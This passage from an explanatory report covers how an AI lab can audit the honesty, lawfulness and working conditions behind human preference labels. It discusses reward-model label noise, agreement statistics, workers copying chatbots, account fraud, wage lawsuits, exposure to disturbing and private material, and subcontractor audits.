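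A lab can reduce its dependence by splitting the work so that no contractor sees a whole project. One firm might write medical questions while another grades the answers, with neither learning which model the work is for. This adds a second set of accounts and subcontractors to audit. The auditor should also check that the lab keeps the work split during busy periods, when a manager with a deadline may send both halves to whichever firm has workers free.

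## Can an audit show that human feedback was honestly and lawfully produced?

A contractor can keep every client's secrets and still deliver ratings from workers who guessed, copied a chatbot's answers or were paid less than the law requires. An audit has to test honesty and lawfulness separately, but the two are connected because a worker who loses money by spending too long on a task has a good reason to stop reading carefully.

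### How a rating becomes a training signal

The lab uses workers' choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns the gap between two scores into the chance that a person prefers the first answer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that 73% of people will choose A. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the workers' choices as well as possible. The lab then trains its main model to write answers that score highly, so the workers' mistakes carry over to the main model.

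Suppose 90% of careful workers prefer A to B, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2 between the reward model's scores for the two. If someone reverses a fifth of the labels at random, only 74% of the labels favour A and the gap falls by more than half, to about 1.05. The reward model still ranks A first, so a test that only counts correct rankings would not detect the reversed labels.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on a public set of human preferences after reversing some of the labels. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. With 10% wrong, the smaller model's ranking accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Errors on close calls did far more damage than the same number of errors on easy pairs. Even the larger model had only two billion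 parameters, so the percentages may not apply to a frontier lab. But an auditor shouldn't accept a reward model's accuracy as proof that its labels are good.

Errors in the same direction are worse than random ones because collecting more labels doesn't cancel them out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how working conditions might change a rater's judgement during a session. For example, if tired workers start to favour shorter answers, the model will learn to write shorter answers. An auditor can look for this by comparing choices from the first and last hours of long shifts.

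### Known answers and second opinions

To catch careless workers, a lab can hide tasks with known answers among the ordinary ones. Suppose each hidden task has two choices and a worker must get at least 8 of 10 right. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of right and wrong guesses, 56 contain eight or more right ones, so a worker who guesses every time passes about 5.5% of the time. If 1,000 people guessed, about 55 would get through. A longer test is better for everyone:

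| Pass mark | Chance that a guesser passes | Chance that a worker who is right 90% of the time fails |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.6% | 4.3% |

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference tasks rarely have a known answer. One solution is to test workers on examples where earlier raters agreed very strongly, as *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) did for a different labelling task. But those examples are easy almost by definition, and Wu's results suggest that errors on hard ones matter most. Passing such a test shows that a worker was paying attention, which is a lower standard than good judgement.

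The lab can also give the same task to two workers and compare their answers. Raw agreement is misleading because two people who guess will often match. Cohen's kappa, a standard agreement score, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two workers choosing between A and B agree on 80 of 100 tasks, and each chooses A half the time. They would agree on about 50 tasks by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. If each chose A 90% of the time, they would agree on about 82 tasks by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Agreement on 80 tasks would then give a kappa of −0.11, slightly worse than chance. An auditor who sees "80% agreement" in a contractor's report should therefore ask how often each worker chose each answer.

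A low kappa can come from honest disagreement about which answer is better, as well as from bad work. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the public dataset Wu used, are noisy. Wu's participants agreed with its labels only 56% of the time. The disagreement must reflect both error and taste, and an agreement score can't separate them.

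Removing workers who seem unreliable can itself change the results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, filtered out the most inconsistent raters from data on harmful content. The majority verdict on whether the content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The auditor should ask whom the lab removed, who approved the rule for removing them, and how much the results changed.

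Timing is a cruder check, but it gives strong evidence when a worker chooses too quickly. At 240 words a minute, reading two 400-word answers takes more than three minutes, so a worker who chose after 12 seconds did not consider them carefully. A long time proves little, since the worker may have left the page open while doing something else.

Workers' explanations of their past choices can be unreliable. Wu had 50 people compare AI answers and justify their picks. On some tasks, the page secretly showed them the answer they had rejected and described it as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and some confidently praised the answer they had rejected. An auditor who interviews workers about old labels may therefore hear sincere reasons that had nothing to do with the original decision. A better test is to give the same worker the same pair of answers a few weeks later, without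 warning, and see whether the choice changes.

### When a chatbot does the rating

A worker who copies a model's answers may pass both the known-answer test and the agreement check. Today's models can answer most easy test questions, and two workers who consult the same model might agree on 95 of 100 balanced choices. That gives a kappa of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the honest pair. Software that looks for AI-written text can't detect this copying when workers only click on a choice, because they write no text for it to check.

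In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used AI when asked to summarise text. That estimate may not hold for other tasks or for today's workers, because summarising is especially easy to hand to a chatbot and chatbots have changed considerably since 2023.

More recent estimates of AI use among online survey participants vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded keystrokes, pasting and tab switching in surveys of 250 people in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use in under 10% of cases on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, and in over 80% on Mechanical Turk, but could not confirm it. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something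 on a page with an open-ended question. This is best treated as an upper limit on AI use, because people also paste their own notes.

The best measurement so far of AI use in online research comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They persuaded 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to share their chat histories and work records, then matched the two. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but they had used it on only 1% of submissions.

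The details are more useful to an auditor than the average:

- The top 5% of workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions, so the lab should look for suspicious workers before suspicious labels.
- About half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check.
- Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions clearly banned AI and a payment decision existed. A contractor's acceptance rate is therefore no evidence that people did the work.
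- Assistance was more common on longer and better-paid tasks.

The last finding is bad news for labs, since expert annotation tasks are long and well paid. The 1% figure may be too low, because most of these workers also used other chatbots whose histories the researchers didn't have. But the researchers studied only frequent ChatGPT users, which pushes the figure up. No frontier lab or annotation contractor appears to have published a comparable measurement of its own workforce.

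If the share really were 1%, copied ratings would do little harm to most projects, because 1% is far below the share of wrong labels that halved the signal in Wu's experiment, and many copied ratings would be right anyway. At 80%, most of the ratings the lab paid for would come from another company's chatbot. The harm also depends on the task. If a lab hires doctors to find mistakes that models miss, a doctor who copies a model's answers defeats the purpose.

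#### A test that can catch copying

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring workers on what their answers add beyond a model's. The lab has a popular model do the same tasks, then checks whether workers agree with each other in ways the model's answers don't explain.

Suppose the model chose A on 200 pairs, and two honest workers each chose B on 50 of them. If they were disagreeing with the model at random, both would choose B on about 12 or 13 of the same pairs. If both choose B on 30, they have probably noticed something the model missed. A worker who copies the model never chooses B on these pairs, so they score zero for added information, however well they score on ordinary agreement.

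This method works best when the lab correctly guesses which model the workers are using. Zhang and colleagues tested it on real labels with simulated cheating, and it was the most reliable of the methods they compared on mixed groups of workers. It can catch people who copy some answers and do the rest honestly. It is weaker against people who form an opinion first and then decide when to follow the model. Catching them may require many tasks with verified answers. A worker with ordinary tastes could also get a low score by honestly agreeing with the model, so a low score is a reason to investigate but shouldn't by itself be a reason to withhold pay.

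The auditor should also find out what the lab does after it catches a worker cheating. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers in which 44 of the 100 with relevant experience had noticed AI-written responses in their data. About 30% of those 44 took no action against the workers, and 14% kept the responses without special treatment. If a lab's contractor removed a worker for copying in June, the lab should be able to show what it did with that worker's labels from May.

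### Sold accounts and false names

Most quality checks rely on the worker being the person the contractor vetted. In 2025 *Business Insider* reported that people were using Facebook groups to buy and sell accounts on annotation platforms. The same year, *Inc.* described internal Scale AI documents about a project for Google that was meant for people with advanced degrees. According to the documents, unqualified workers got onto the project and submitted poor or AI-written work. Scale disputed the article and said its safeguards removed spam before delivery.

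In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies under stolen identities. She kept the companies' laptops at her home, so the workers appeared to be in the United States. The case was about technology jobs in general, but the same method would fool an annotation contractor that only checks where a login comes from.

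An identity check at sign-up shows who opened the account. To find out who uses it now, the auditor can pick active accounts at random and ask for a short video call the same day. During the call, the worker does one ordinary task. The auditor should also call workers whose accounts share a bank account or a device, although there can be an innocent explanation, such as a married couple sharing both. If the account is registered to a cardiologist, another cardiologist should ask the questions, because a confident impostor could easily fool an auditor without medical training.

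Some workers will miss the call because they are asleep or at another job. The contractor should offer them a second appointment before it suspends anyone.

### Pay and employment status

*Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, a post by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, describes the settlement of a lawsuit against Scale. Steve McKinney, a former worker, sued the company in December 2024 for treating its annotators as independent contractors. The suit alleged that Scale periodically took screenshots of workers' computers and cut their pay when a task took longer than it had estimated. Scale denied the claims. A San Francisco court has preliminarily approved the $12.5 million settlement, which covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. The settlement does not decide whether the annotators were legally employees.

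Whether annotators are classified as employees or contractors matters because contractors don't get the minimum wage, overtime or paid breaks that California gives employees. State law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things: that it doesn't control the work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker runs an independent business doing the same kind of work. A company whose business is labelled data will struggle to prove that labelling is outside its usual business.

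Suppose a platform pays $10 for a task it estimates will take 30 minutes, a rate of $20 an hour. If the task really takes 50 minutes, the worker earns $12 an hour, below California's 2026 minimum of $16.90. The platform's report would still show $20. The auditor can calculate the real rate from the lab's task logs, which usually record when each worker opened and finished a task, plus any unpaid training.

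The same estimate can also make the data worse. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024), McKinney's complaint alleged that workers didn't get enough time to write safety material, including possible responses to questions about self-harm. If that is true, the labs that bought the work received rushed answers on the subjects that needed the most care.

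Auditors can also look for unpaid work in suspended accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a worker on Outlier, a Scale platform, who earned $20 to $30 and then received a suspension email instead of the money. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but didn't answer its specific questions. Some suspended workers have cheated, so the auditor should sample suspensions and check the evidence for each, whether anyone heard an appeal, and what happened to the unpaid balance.

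A lab may not be able to rely on government inspectors to check that its human feedback was lawfully produced. The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale AI in May 2025, on the same day that another former worker sued the company over wages, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*.

A high contract price doesn't guarantee decent pay for workers. In January 2023 *TIME* reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama, an annotation company with a large office in Nairobi, $12.50 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama said the price also covered its other costs, including managers and infrastructure, and OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental-health support.

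### Disturbing material

People have to label harmful text and images before a model can learn to refuse them. In *Schuster v. Scale AI*, a federal case in California, workers allege that such material harmed them psychologically (Workforce Bulletin's *Training Artificial Intelligence and Employer Liability*).

The longest-running disputes are in Kenya and involve people who moderated Facebook posts for Meta through Sama. Moderation is a different job from annotation, but the two share an employer and some of the same material. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that moderators could sue Meta there, even though Sama had employed them. In a separate case, 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, about $28 million, from Meta and Sama's Kenyan company (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). The dispute over moderators'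 mental health was continuing in November 2026 (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*). A lab therefore can't assume that a contractor will bear all the legal risk.

Contractors often promise counselling, limits on exposure to disturbing material and a right to refuse certain tasks. The right to refuse is the easiest to test. The auditor lists the workers who used it over the past six months and compares their hours before and after they refused. If their hours fell from 35 a week to 10, other workers will have learned not to refuse. Counselling records are too private for an auditor to read, but the contractor can supply the number of requests and the average wait for an appointment.

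### Private footage from smart glasses

Annotators also see things that users never expected a stranger to watch. In late February 2026, Swedish journalists reported that workers at one of Meta's Kenyan subcontractors had been reviewing video from customers' AI glasses. Some clips showed people undressing, using the toilet or having sex, according to *De sitter og gransker dypt intimt datamateriale* (Nag, 2026).

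Customers in the US then sued Meta. An amended class action of 31 August alleges that Meta passed footage to Sama, and it adds bystanders allegedly recorded by other people's glasses (The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026)). The plaintiffs also claim that Meta secretly stored private videos to train its models, according to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*. More users had filed similar suits by late September (MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026)). No judgment on these allegations appears to be public.

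Bystanders' claims are the hardest for a lab to guard against with paperwork, because a person in the background of a video hasn't agreed to the terms that allow human review, even if the customer has. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in chat logs when a user pastes in a friend's medical letter.

An auditor should look at the task queue as an annotator sees it, because a privacy policy won't show what private material the filter missed. Reading a random sample of real tasks exposes private material to another person, so the auditor should start with planted tasks. Lab employees could film themselves with a fake bank card, a fake prescription and a visible face, then send the clips through the normal product. If the annotator's screen shows the card number, the filter has failed. The auditor can then check whether annotators have a button to report private material, how often they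 press it, and whether anyone deletes the reported clips.

### Does screen recording help?

A contractor that records workers' screens can catch those who paste from a chatbot or let someone else use their account. Xu and Malkin found that copying and pasting was a relatively reliable sign of AI use, and they recommend that researchers record keystrokes. Their participants had agreed to this for a survey of five or ten minutes, but an annotator might be monitored this way for 30 hours a week, often on a personal computer that also holds bank statements and family messages.

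Recording workers produces far more material than anyone can review. If 1,000 workers each work 30 hours a week and the software takes a picture every five minutes, the contractor collects 360,000 pictures a week. Almost nobody will look at them, but a thief can still copy them, and workers suing Mercor allege that this happened.

Close monitoring can also hurt the company that does it in court. The McKinney complaint cited the alleged screenshots as evidence that Scale controlled its workers, which is one factor that makes them employees under California law. The software also can't detect a phone beside the laptop, so a worker who reads answers off one will appear honest.

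For most projects, the lab could get much of the benefit while collecting less data. The task page can record when a worker pasted something without recording the content. The known-answer tests and Zhang and colleagues' method need no recording. Where a project needs video, workers can use a remote desktop that contains only the task, and the contractor can delete the recordings after 30 days unless a dispute is open.

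An auditor can test whether the monitoring is justified by asking the contractor how many cases of cheating it caught last year that simpler checks had missed. If the contractor can't answer, it is collecting sensitive data without knowing whether the data is needed. Workers should also be told about the recording before they accept the job, which the auditor can check by comparing the date of the notice with the date of the first screenshot.

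### Two sets of criteria

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI companies, has published guidance for companies that buy this kind of work. Fairwork, a research project based at Oxford, rates the platforms and companies that supply it.

| | Partnership on AI's sourcing guidance | Fairwork's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it judges | The lab that designs and buys the work | The company that organises the workers |
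| Main subjects | A living wage, a pilot, suitable workers, tested instructions, communication with workers | Pay, conditions, contracts, management, representation |
| Evidence | Whatever the lab records about its own projects | Public documents, workers' interviews and the company's own evidence |
| Result | No score | Up to 10 points |

The Partnership's guidance is more useful for auditing the lab, because it covers decisions that the lab makes and can change. For example, a lab that runs a pilot, timing a few people on a new task before setting the price, can discover that the task takes 50 minutes rather than the expected 30. An internal auditor can ask for the pilot results for each large project and compare them with the price. But the guidance is voluntary, so an auditor can't fault a lab for breaching it unless the lab has adopted it.

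Fairwork's score is better for comparing contractors, and its researchers speak to workers independently. A company earns a point only if there is evidence for it, so a low score can mean bad conditions or a lack of proof. The score also describes a company only at the time of the assessment. Fairwork assessed Sama in 2023, three years before the glasses reports, so a lab that relied on that assessment in 2026 would not have learned about the footage.

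Neither one tests whether the labels are any good. A well-paid worker with a contract and a union can still copy from a chatbot.

### Testing a subcontracted workforce

The lab's contractor may pass the work to a local firm, which may use a broker to recruit the annotators. Auditors can reach these workers by three methods, but each misses a lot.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
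| Site visit | Overcrowding, phones in a restricted room, no private space for counselling | People who work from home, the night shift, anything the managers tidied up first |
| Payroll sample | Late or missing pay, unlawful deductions, hourly earnings below the minimum | Unrecorded hours, fees that a broker collects in cash, anyone who rents another person's account |
| Confidential interviews | Threats, unpaid training, pressure to use someone else's login | People who are afraid to speak, and people who have already left |

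The auditor should start from the lab's own task log and check who was paid for the work on each account. Suppose the log lists 60 accounts. The contractor's payroll covers 51, and a local firm can show payments for another seven, but nobody can say who received the money for the last two. Those accounts may have been sold or shared, or a broker may be keeping the pay.

Interviews need the most preparation. An independent interviewer who speaks the workers' language should hold them away from the office, by phone if necessary, and should also interview people who have recently left. Many annotators have signed strict confidentiality agreements, so the contractor should first confirm in writing that they may talk to the auditor about their working conditions. The interviewer should speak to enough people that a manager can't guess who complained, and the report shouldn't quote anyone in a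 way that identifies them.

Even then, workers may reasonably decide that answering honestly is too risky. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would cut 1,108 jobs in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract, and said that it had tried to keep the work (Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026)). Most of those workers were on the Meta contract, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. The announcement came two months after the Swedish reports. That timing doesn't prove that the reports caused Meta's decision, but an annotator in Nairobi could easily conclude that talking about a client's work can lead the client to end the contract. A lab that wants frank answers should commit in advance to working with the contractor to fix problems before it considers leaving, and should tell the workers so.

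The records also have to outlast the contractor. Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama told its creditors in November that it was liquidating, and blamed lawsuits. A right to audit is of little use if the contractor has no staff left to find the files. The lab should therefore collect pay summaries, proof of data deletion and the results of quality checks every quarter, while someone at the contractor can still explain them.
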